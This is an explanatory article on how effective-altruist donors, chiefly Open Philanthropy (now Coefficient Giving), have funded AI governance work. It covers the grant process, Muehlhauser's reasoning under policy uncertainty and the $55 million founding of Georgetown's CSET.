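# Effective altruist funding of AI policy institutions and the founding of CSET

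## The funder, the movement and how private money reaches policy

Since 2015, donors connected with effective altruism have founded or sustained organizations that advise governments on artificial intelligence. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. The main grantmaker is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its largest early AI grant, since exceeded by others, was the $55 million that Georgetown University used to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, in January 2019. Other grants have gone to people and institutions working on American, British and European AI policy. Specialists call this field AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI.

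### Why part of a charity movement came to fear AI

EA goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The idea was to treat charity like a math problem and ask which causes saved the most lives per dollar (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Adherents soon began comparing whole problems in the same way, asking how many individuals each one affects and how badly, how little others are doing about it, and whether more money or work would help.

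AI does very well on that test for anyone who accepts the argument in *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website. The argument is that the leading AI companies want to build systems at least as good as people at every task, and may well succeed this century, perhaps within a decade. Technology would then advance much faster, with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. If people handle the change badly, a tiny elite could gain extreme power, or everyone could lose control of the systems. Losing control would also affect all later generations, which matters greatly to longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Yet only a few thousand researchers work on making AI systems keep to human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making them more powerful.

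Every step in that argument can be disputed, but it does not depend on a high probability of disaster, since a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain but smaller one. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, described the original reasoning to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome."

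The movement as a whole never adopted this view. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 70 percent of some 1,850 respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many gave global health and poverty that rating (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). Concern about AI has risen steadily since the question was first included, and it is higher among the most engaged members. Respondents who defer more to mainstream experts rated AI risk lower.

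### Open Philanthropy and its donors

The money comes mainly from a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) traces Moskovitz's wealth to Facebook, which he helped launch in 2004, and the software company Asana, which he helped launch in 2008. The couple also invested early in the AI developer Anthropic. Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2011 they founded Good Ventures, a foundation through which they intend to give away nearly everything they have. Most people told them to follow their passions, which "didn't get us very far," they write in *Our Story*. A conversation with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, helped more. He explained that iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability, is easy to prevent by adding iodine to salt, and they wondered how many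 other problems like it there were.

Good Ventures and GiveWell's joint project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It formed as a limited liability company, which left it free to support more than tax-exempt charities.

By then the organization had taken up AI. In May 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority that year. He also defined "transformative AI", a term that recurs in the organization's later writing, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He expected the results to be good on the whole,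 but he worried about misuse, for instance by terrorists or authoritarian rulers, and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a goal that its programmers specified badly. He thought a globally catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely but deserved attention because the stakes were so large.

In that essay, Karnofsky observed that most of the few organizations then working on these risks were connected to the EA community, and that their staff overlapped little with mainstream AI researchers. He also wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to work out how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI, but hardly any such institutions existed.

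The sums have since grown much larger. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. These totals don't list policy work separately, so they don't show how much went to influencing governments. The organization has also committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 to the global health programs that GiveWell recommends, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026).

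### How a grant gets approved and paid

Usually the grantmaker finds the grantee, not the other way round. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the normal course. A staff investigator talks to a promising organization and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they like it, one to three months of closer inquiry follow, or four to six for a complex or multi-year grant. The investigator then submits a fuller case to managers and leadership, who tend to decide within a week or two. (The AI team has lately moved much faster: in 2026 it approved $10 million toward a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.)

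This approval is conditional because Coefficient Giving LLC, the company that employs the investigators, generally does not pay grants itself. It sends a recommendation to a body that does. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists these bodies as the Good Ventures Foundation, the public charity Coefficient Giving Advisors, a separate Action Fund, and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes). The paying body does its own legal checks and makes the formal decision.

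That last step rarely changes the outcome. More than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. Good Ventures has no full-time staff. In 2023 it paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and only about $4 million on other grants. Open Philanthropy's staff and leadership therefore effectively choose the grants, although both donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, sit on the LLC's board, which Tuna chairs.

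After payment, the investigator typically checks in with the grantee about every six months. Coefficient Giving does not ask for formal written reports by default, so outsiders have little information about what a grant achieved.

On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and turned its programs into funds that any large donor can join. The new name marked a change in whose money the organization handles. For most of its life it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures," according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and many outsiders thought the two were the same. Other donors later began to contribute, supplying about 15 percent of the funds it raised or directed in 2024 (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*) and over $200 million of a total of more than $1 billion in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from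 the CEO*).

The public grants database generally left out funding from donors other than Good Ventures, and the relaunched website replaced the central database with a set of featured grants for each fund. A tally of AI policy grants based on public records will therefore probably be too low for recent years, though the records are better for the period around CSET's founding.

### From a grant to a government decision

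A Washington think tank is a research organization that writes for people in government. Its staff, a mix of scholars and former officials, write reports and short memos and often answer questions by phone. Most think tanks are nonprofits funded by foundations, companies and governments. Some, including CSET, are part of a university. Think tanks have an audience because officials are short of time. A congressional aide may cover all of technology policy along with two or three other subjects, and cannot spend six months learning how companies make computer chips. An analyst who has already done so can help, especially if they can explain it in two pages.

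Research is the slowest way for private money to reach policy and the hardest to trace. An official may use a report's findings, or its way of dividing up a problem, without citing it. Briefings are more direct, but they mostly happen in private. Testimony before a congressional committee leaves a public transcript, but the funding behind it can still go undisclosed. House rules require outside witnesses to disclose federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not gifts from American foundations.

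Funders can also help place people in government. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities and nonprofits can lend staff to federal agencies for a limited time and may keep paying some or all of their salaries. Fellowship programs place people in congressional offices, and other programs train specialists whom agencies later hire. Berger told Smith that experts at philanthropically funded safety organizations could one day work for the regulators. Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he saw fit. Matheny used it for both a training program in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers need.

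Private money can also reach policy through official commissions and advisory committees. Their members often keep their outside jobs while they serve, and a commission's small staff needs outside help with drafts and data. A think tank that can supply either may influence recommendations issued in the government's name.

In tax law, lobbying means trying to influence legislation; advising an agency about a regulation does not count. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code may lobby as long as this is not a substantial part of its activities, but it may not campaign for or against candidates. A private foundation such as Good Ventures faces a punitive tax on money it spends on or earmarks for lobbying, though it may pay for nonpartisan research and give general support to charities that do some lobbying. A social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4), such as Coefficient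 Giving's Action Fund, may lobby without limit in pursuit of its mission.

Most of what think tanks do therefore falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. As a result, charities can lawfully fund it, and lobbying disclosures do not cover most of it.

### What "EA-linked" means

We call an organization "EA-linked" or "EA-backed" only where a documented tie exists, and we state the tie each time (funding, past employment or self-description). Journalists and politicians often use these terms without specifying the connection. Coefficient Giving clearly meets our standard. *Effective altruism in depth* calls it "a foundation inspired by effective altruism," and it has funded much of the movement's infrastructure, including a grant of about $23 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Berger told Smith that EA's goal of using reason and evidence to help others is "pretty core" to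 the work, but that many of the staff come from outside the movement.

A grantee's only tie to Open Philanthropy is often its funding, which is poor evidence of what the grantee believes. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen cite two studies of whether language models help people create biological weapons. One found that models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy had funded both groups. It chose these examples itself, and two groups can disagree about the size of a risk while both assuming that it deserves study. A funder can shape which questions a field asks without dictating the answers. Still, if Open Philanthropy paid part of a CSET or RAND researcher's salary, that does not show what the researcher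 thinks about AI catastrophe or effective altruism.

### Timeline

- 2015: Open Philanthropy begins funding work on AI safety.
- May 2016: Karnofsky names AI risk a major priority for the year.
- June 2017: Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell.
- August 2018: Congress creates the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.
- January 2019: Georgetown University founds CSET with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.
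- March 2021: The commission publishes its final report.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- November 2022: FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, files for bankruptcy.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- November 2023: The UK government announces its AI Safety Institute.
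- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- September 2026: Trump administration officials publicly attack effective altruism, as Forlini reports.
- By November 26, 2026: Anthropic has gone public, as Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.
- November 30, 2026: Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures commit a further $3.5 billion to global health.

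## Deciding what to fund when the effects of policy are uncertain

Open Philanthropy had money for AI policy before it knew which policies it wanted. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, acknowledged this in a 2020 post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which explains what the organization had funded and why.

He began with a success from another field. When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at its nuclear facilities. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter and several colleagues wrote its best-known report. Shortly before they published it, Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Later that year the senators introduced a bill Carter had helped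 draft. By 2013 the Nunn-Lugar program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

The case appeals to funders because a foundation paid for a report and thousands of warheads were eliminated, but the report may not have been the reason the bill existed. In one of Muehlhauser's footnotes, Carter recalls that Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. The report may still have improved the bill or won over other senators, as Nunn remembered. Carter's group also had an advantage that AI funders lacked, since hardly anyone in 1991 doubted that fewer loose nuclear weapons would be good. Muehlhauser offered the case only as proof that governing a technology can matter a great deal. He added that he was not likening AI to loose warheads or calling for aggressive arms control.

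### Two questions without answers

With AI, the goal itself was uncertain. Muehlhauser asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely, or would let countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation take the lead. He asked the same about speeding up AI development. Faster economic growth might make politics less zero-sum, but there would be less time to build and test safeguards.

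He called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning that you don't know whether reaching a goal would do good or harm overall. Ordinary doubt about whether a campaign will succeed is a much smaller problem, as his example shows. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and otherwise does nothing. On average it yields 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but the average falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units and the cost of each unit doubles to $50,000.

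Cutting the chance of success from 40 to 20 percent, with no risk of harm, would have lowered the grant's expected value just as much. If the chance of harm rose to 40 percent, the expected value would be zero, and if it rose any higher, the funder should keep the money.

Uncertainty about whether a policy would do good or harm matters especially to Open Philanthropy because it practices hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. One large success can justify nine grants that do nothing, since those nine cost only money. If some of the nine do harm, the success has to make up for that too. Open Philanthropy also wants a minimum amount of good per dollar, and this uncertainty often put a policy goal below that minimum. Muehlhauser ran into the problem more often in governance than in grants for technical research.

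The calculation is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as he said, but nobody had real percentages to put into it. By 2021 he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and they still could not agree on whether faster or slower AI progress was safer. He thought they agreed less, if anything, than they had a few years earlier, perhaps because there were more of them. He warned newcomers that several people, including himself, had tried to work out which goals were worth pursuing and had made little progress. This surprised at least one reader, who had seen hardly any of the usual planning tools, such as scenario exercises or even a list of candidate goals. The reader suspected that people had neglected the work more than they had failed at it.

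### What the money went to instead

Muehlhauser chose four kinds of work that could go ahead without an answer to the big questions:

- research on how AI might develop and which goals would help, for instance at GovAI, a group then housed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)
- research and advocacy for the few goals that he had come to trust
- building up the field through scholarships, career advice and support for new institutions
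- training and advice for governments and companies, for instance through CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington institute that ran AI seminars for congressional staff

His main example of a trusted goal was "high assurance", meaning well-founded confidence that an AI system will behave as intended. He wanted better methods for achieving it and wider awareness of how hard that is. This seems about as safe as a policy goal can be, but it could still backfire, since a military that trusts its AI systems will probably use them more.

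He also listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, with a rough guess at how much of each had gone to that purpose.

| Year | Grants | Over 90% for governance | Recipients of those grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 | George Mason University |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | Center for a New American Security (CNAS), UCLA, Yale |
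| 2018 | 7 | 3 | CNAS, FHI, Wilson Center |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | CSET |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 | CNAS (2), Wilson Center (2), Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), FHI for GovAI, MIT, RAND, the researcher Andrew Lohn, the consultancies WestExec and RHGM, Stanford's security center CISAC, World Economic Forum, scholarships |

The early grants went mostly to groups that already worried about advanced AI, such as FHI and the Future of Life Institute, and covered much besides policy. Some supported the same person at successive institutions, as with Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, at Yale in 2017 and at FHI in 2018. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the group's founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades, as speculative at the time.

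By 2020 many of the grant recipients were part of Washington's national security establishment. Few of them shared the funder's philosophy. In 2021 Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermists. He said the vast majority of his governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it.

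The number of grants is a poor guide to how much money was given. There were only two grants in 2019, but one was the $55 million for CSET. Muehlhauser did not report a total for governance, and many grants also paid for other work in proportions he could only guess at.

### Does advice avoid the problem?

Funding advice and training is attractive because the funder doesn't need to know which policy is right. Officials who understand AI better should make better policy choices.

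The value of funding policy advice depends on whether the advice improves officials' decisions, as some arithmetic in the style of Muehlhauser's example shows. If a law is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, getting it passed is worth nothing on average. Leaving the choice to an official who makes the right call half the time is also worth nothing on average. Advice that raises the official's success rate to 60 percent is worth 10 units, even though the funder still doesn't know whether the law is good. Advice that lowers the rate to 40 percent does 10 units of harm.

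A funder who pays for policy advice instead of backing a particular law still has to judge whether the advice is good. This is easier, because a funder can check the accuracy of a study of chip factories far more easily than whether a law will prevent a catastrophe decades from now. But accurate advice may not lead to good policy, because officials have their own aims. Muehlhauser thought advice was especially relevant on "great power technology competition". An accurate briefing on Chinese AI could persuade an official to speed up American AI, and Muehlhauser did not know whether that would be good or bad.

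In 2020 Muehlhauser counted a study of semiconductor supply chains by CSET's Saif Khan among the work that had probably improved the odds of a good outcome, if only very slightly. Six months after the US imposed chip export controls in October 2022, he left them off a list of policies he tentatively favored because he saw both pros and cons, though he thought they might be a necessary complement to policies on the list. Research on chips may have influenced the government's decision, but it had not settled whether restricting them was wise.

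Another argument for training people is that they can learn now and act later. In 2021 Muehlhauser advised longtermists to spend years building credibility so that they could help once the right policies became clearer. He guessed that if a decisive period for AI came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. His plan works only if the right policies become clear before decisions have to be made. Coefficient Giving now warns that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, in which case some of these people will have to act while still unsure which policies are right.

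Advice and training therefore reduce uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm, without removing it. The outcome still depends on officials and trainees whom the funder does not control and who may not share its aims. Funding them is still a better bet than lobbying for a law that might backfire, but better-informed decisions are not necessarily safer, and a funder that treats them as safer is assuming that its grants will help.

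### From open questions to policy proposals

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began asking Muehlhauser what governments should do. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) gave an answer he would not have given in 2020. He thought the United States generally over-regulates, but he considered AI an exception because so many experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome.

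Several of his ideas would let the government see and control who builds the most powerful models. Developers would need a license to build them, and the government would restrict their export, perhaps applying these rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold). It would also track advanced chips, require security features in them and license large clusters of them. Developers would have to report certain incidents, protect their models from theft and let independent auditors test them, and their liability for harm would be clearer. The government would fund research on safety and information security, and relax antitrust rules slightly so that rival companies could cooperate on safety. The last idea was a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly in an emergency, such as a power switch not connected to any network.

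He attached caveats nearly as long as the list. He warned that the ideas were his own opinions and not Open Philanthropy's, that nobody had examined any of them closely enough, and that any of them could do more harm than good. He disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reprinted the ideas with a note that he was not speaking for his employer. One critic took the proposal for chips as a plan for total surveillance of computing, and predicted that it would drive activity underground and damage effective altruism's reputation.

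Some of these judgments were unstable. In a footnote on policies he had left out, Muehlhauser wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favored subsidies for chip factories and AI research in the United States. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner, though he said more analysis could change his mind again. A grant made in early 2022 to promote such subsidies would, within a year, have been supporting a policy he thought was probably harmful.

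He did partly avoid the question of how fast AI should advance. He argued that being able to slow AI down during the most dangerous period mattered more than slowing it down now, and most of his 12 ideas would help create that ability, which could be worth having even before knowing when to use it.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy's leaders organized their strategy more simply. Berger and Oehlsen divided the work on AI risk into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what new models can do, mainly by testing them, and forecasting what comes next. Safeguards include technical methods, laws, and companies' promises to add protections once a model reaches a given level of danger. Capacity means people and institutions, so it covers much of what Muehlhauser was already funding in 2020.

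The change is clearest in the safeguards. Berger and Oehlsen named specific bills they found valuable, including California's SB 53, which required large developers to adopt certain safety practices. They also said it was very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. This partly answers the old question about speed, and it is in tension with Muehlhauser's doubts about subsidies, since countries usually keep a lead by moving fast.

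Open Philanthropy had meanwhile begun to support more open advocacy. It recommended $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes promoting AI as an issue, and $2.32 million over two years for Global Shield, which presses governments for measures against catastrophic risks. Grants of the older kind also continued. Good Ventures gave the Tony Blair Institute $636,000 in November 2024 for papers, roundtables and policy briefings, and later gave GovAI nearly $3 million.

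By then it was clear that advocacy could do damage even when its goal was sound. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, talks in the US Senate led to no significant law, and a well-organized lobby against safety regulation emerged. Berger had not predicted opposition on that scale and wondered whether "avoidable oversteps" by safety advocates had contributed to it. He thought the first version of the California bill had mobilized some thoughtful and influential opponents. If he is right, some of the harm came from how advocates pursued their goal, which Muehlhauser's two questions did not cover.

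Some advocates draw the opposite lesson and argue that funders had become too comfortable with research. By one count, US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, which they say left good proposals waiting for someone to draft them as bills and argue for them. The complaint is fair when a proposal is ready and its likely effects are well understood, but Muehlhauser's list shows that few proposals met that standard in 2023.

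### A more active funder

Open Philanthropy's governance team held its first open call for proposals in 2024. The *Request for proposals* covered six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, company policy, international agreements, law, and analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year. Reviewers also considered whether applicants had identified the main ways their project could fail or do harm, which made applicants partly responsible for assessing whether its effects would be good or bad.

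The team has since closed that call. Muehlhauser (2026) explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that important gaps had drawn no good applications, so staff now identify a gap themselves, recruit a founder and help set up the organization. Coefficient Giving described one such line of work, on safety practices inside AI companies, as a top priority of the governance team in a late-2025 job notice.

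Open Philanthropy used to give grantees a lot of freedom and knowingly funded people who disagreed with one another, so a mistaken view at headquarters did limited damage. A funder that designs the organizations itself may well produce better ones, but it weakens this protection because it depends more on its own judgment about which goals are good. Berger warned in his March 2026 letter against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". He also said that the organization still had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was spreading its bets.

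In July 2026 Caleb Watney took over grants for US AI policy from Muehlhauser's team (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). The team now concentrates on AI governance more broadly and on international policy. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that aims to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress. Someone can want faster vaccines and still want caution with the most powerful AI models, but some of the institute's work may have effects on AI that are hard to judge. For example, it works on high-skilled immigration, and in 2023 Muehlhauser could not decide whether bringing more AI talent to the United States would help or hurt.

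### How much goes to governance

Nobody outside the organization can say exactly how much it spends on AI governance, but Berger gives figures for technical safety research of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Subtracting these from the AI totals of $168 million and $351 million leaves about $122 million and $194 million for everything else, including security, training and general field-building. If the totals include governance and count technical grants in the same way, governance spending was at most these amounts and probably well below them.

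On the same assumptions, funding for technical research more than tripled in a year, while funding for everything else grew by about 60 percent. That fits Berger's view in early 2025 that policy had been disappointing and technical research was producing results.

The sums are now far larger. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. The largest AI safety grant in its history, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for technical alignment research. Epoch AI, which falls under visibility, mainly produces information by tracking and forecasting AI progress. It received $68 million over three years, more than CSET's founding grant.

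## Founding a think tank with a $55 million grant

CSET was the biggest test of the idea that good advice is worth paying for even when the funder doesn't know which policies are right. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, the concept for the center came from Jason Matheny, who had recently left a senior job in US intelligence and became its founding director. Planning began in 2018. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in January 2019, and Muehlhauser (2019) announced it on February 28 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. By then Open Philanthropy had given a little over $110 million to work on AI risk, about half of it for this new center.

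### Why a new institution

Open Philanthropy already funded established Washington think tanks, including CNAS and the Wilson Center, and could have paid one of them to hire more AI specialists. It did not publish a comparison of that option with founding a new think tank, but the people involved all described a gap that existing groups were not filling. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, Matheny said that policymakers' demand for analysis of AI had grown much faster than the supply over the previous four years. He told The Washington Post, in *Georgetown Launches Think Tank on Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), that technologists can overlook how policy works and policymakers can overlook how technology works.

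Helen Toner, another of CSET's founders, explained in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) why other think tanks and universities had not met the demand. They were short of money and time, which made it hard to start on a new subject. Too few people also understood machine learning in detail and could discuss it with an undersecretary of defense in useful terms.

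A dedicated center could also be much larger than a program inside someone else's think tank. Toner recalled in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that when the founders said they wanted an organization for emerging technology and national security, people asked whether they meant four people. By July 2019 CSET had about 30 people. The founders' model was RAND in the early Cold War, when its researchers worked out what nuclear weapons meant for deterrence.

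The founders considered working on biotechnology from the start but left it to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins, which was already doing work that Toner called excellent. They chose to focus on AI for the first two years and kept the option of moving to another subject, such as quantum computing, if AI lost its relevance to policy.

Open Philanthropy wrote on its public page about the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, that it expected any new organization to face significant challenges, many of them unforeseeable.

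### The host, the director and the team

Georgetown's reputation and connections made up for some of CSET's newness. Toner attributed the center's successful start to demand in Washington, Matheny's leadership, and a university that policymakers already respected. Joel Hellman, dean of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, told The Hoya, the student newspaper, that the founders chose Georgetown mainly for its ties to the defense, intelligence, legislative and regulatory communities, and for its networks in Asia and Europe. Toner told Wiblin that the university's name also reassured people considering joining an organization that was still working out what it did. Open Philanthropy's grants went to CSET through the university, whose policy on financial conflicts of interest covers the center.

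Matheny brought connections of his own. The Washington Post noted that from 2015 to 2018 he had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He had been an assistant director of national intelligence and had sat on White House committees on AI and biosecurity, according to *Former IARPA head lands three new White House tech roles*. He was also a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy effectively checked his references with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they considered him credible and well informed.

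Matheny's earlier work overlapped with the interests of effective altruists. He had spent many years in global health and contributed to *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a World Bank publication. He had also co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on growing meat from cells. Open Philanthropy believed that he broadly shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible." The phrase is close to a definition of effective altruism, but it is the funder's description of Matheny, not his own.

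Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, theorizes that CSET exists only because of Matheny. He thinks the center's funders had not been considering the security risks of China's progress in AI, and that only someone they already trusted could have persuaded them to build an organization around the subject. This fits Matheny's role in conceiving the center and the weight that Open Philanthropy put on his leadership. Schneider probably underestimates how much Open Philanthropy had already thought about security, since it had made grants to CNAS in 2017 and 2018. But nothing suggests that it would have started a center of this size without Matheny.

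Most of the founding team came from the world CSET wanted to advise. Of the seven colleagues Open Philanthropy listed alongside Matheny, four had worked in government:

- Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had held senior posts at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security.
- William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main specialist on Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works from public material.
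- Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.
- Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon.

The other three were Toner, Georgetown cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan, and Tessa Baker, a former consultant to federal agencies. Only Toner came from Open Philanthropy's staff. She had been a senior research analyst there, advising policymakers and grantmakers on AI, and then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of GovAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. She was still in China when she heard about CSET, and taking the job was "such an obvious choice," she told Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. Wiblin disclosed that CSET's biggest donor was also funding 80,000 Hours.

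### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy expected rapid progress in AI to bring more frequent demands for government action, such as major funding decisions or regulation. The effects of such action would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019, so it wanted officials to have good information when they had to decide. It also thought that people in national security cared too much about staying technologically ahead, a view also found in Richard Danzig's report *Technology Roulette*. A lead over rivals doesn't prevent accidents, and pursuing one could make a dangerous arms race more likely. Open Philanthropy hoped that officials who took those dangers seriously would help reduce them.

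CSET set out to assess technological developments around the world, especially in countries of interest to US policymakers, to offer practical options through reports and briefings, and to prepare its staff, students and affiliates for important jobs in policy. Open Philanthropy called the grant "an excellent bet" by the standards of hits-based giving, and the best opportunity it expected to see for some time.

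The grant came to $11 million a year for five years. Open Philanthropy said it was so large partly because a new center needs long-term support to get started. Murdick later said that this kind of funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without worrying about short-term deliverables. It also required Open Philanthropy to trust the center's leaders to choose those topics well.

### The doubts

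Open Philanthropy published several reservations about the grant on a page that CSET's staff reviewed before publication. One was that it might be too early to give policymakers useful advice, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood. CSET might also prompt regulation too soon by drawing attention to AI, which Open Philanthropy thought could do harm. The case for the grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy "would need to reconsider" its support if he left.

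CSET mostly avoided giving premature advice by starting with more immediate questions. By July 2019 it was preparing recommendations on H-1B visas and green cards to help the United States attract and keep AI researchers. It had also urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create a place to test AI products and to develop technical standards for their safety and reliability. None of this required a view on when transformative AI would arrive. But some of the early work had little direct connection to the catastrophic risks that had led Open Philanthropy to fund AI policy.

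Toner was wary of clumsy regulation. She had recently testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that AI was not a discrete product the country could keep inside its borders. Researchers shared nearly all their new ideas online, and companies gave away the software tools for using them. She suggested checking any proposal about AI by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether it still made sense.

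Wiblin asked Toner about the question that had troubled Muehlhauser, whether influencing a government would help or hurt. Toner agreed that this uncertainty was a good argument against grand plans with many steps. But she expected various parts of the government to act on AI whatever CSET did, and thought a think tank could help make those actions better informed and more likely to work as intended.

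Open Philanthropy's list of risks left out the possibility that CSET would itself encourage the pursuit of technological superiority. CSET took many of its topics from conversations with policymakers, and Toner said in 2019 that much of its work was on US–China competition because policymakers were asking about it. A center that chooses its topics this way will find it hard to change what officials want.

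### Adding up the grants

Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET, awarded between January 2019 and August 2021, total $101.92 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large California grantmaker, gave $2 million in November 2019 for a program on AI and cybersecurity, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program*.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose and term |
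|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55,000,000 | Founding CSET, five years |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2,000,000 | CyberAI program, two years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8,000,000 | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38,920,000 | General support, three years |
| **Total** | | **$103,920,000** | |

Other published figures do not match these. In August 2021 CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had added $42 million to its grant, bringing total funding for 2019 through 2025 to more than $100 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* put Open Philanthropy's support between 2019 and 2021 at $97 million, the sum of $55 million and $42 million.

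The $42 million is hard to account for. It is $3.08 million more than the August 2021 grant, but $4.92 million less than the two 2021 grants combined. The Examiner probably used CSET's figure for the August grant in its total and left out the January grant. Open Philanthropy also gave Georgetown about $486,000 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, but it made the first grant for that in December 2021, too late to explain the difference.

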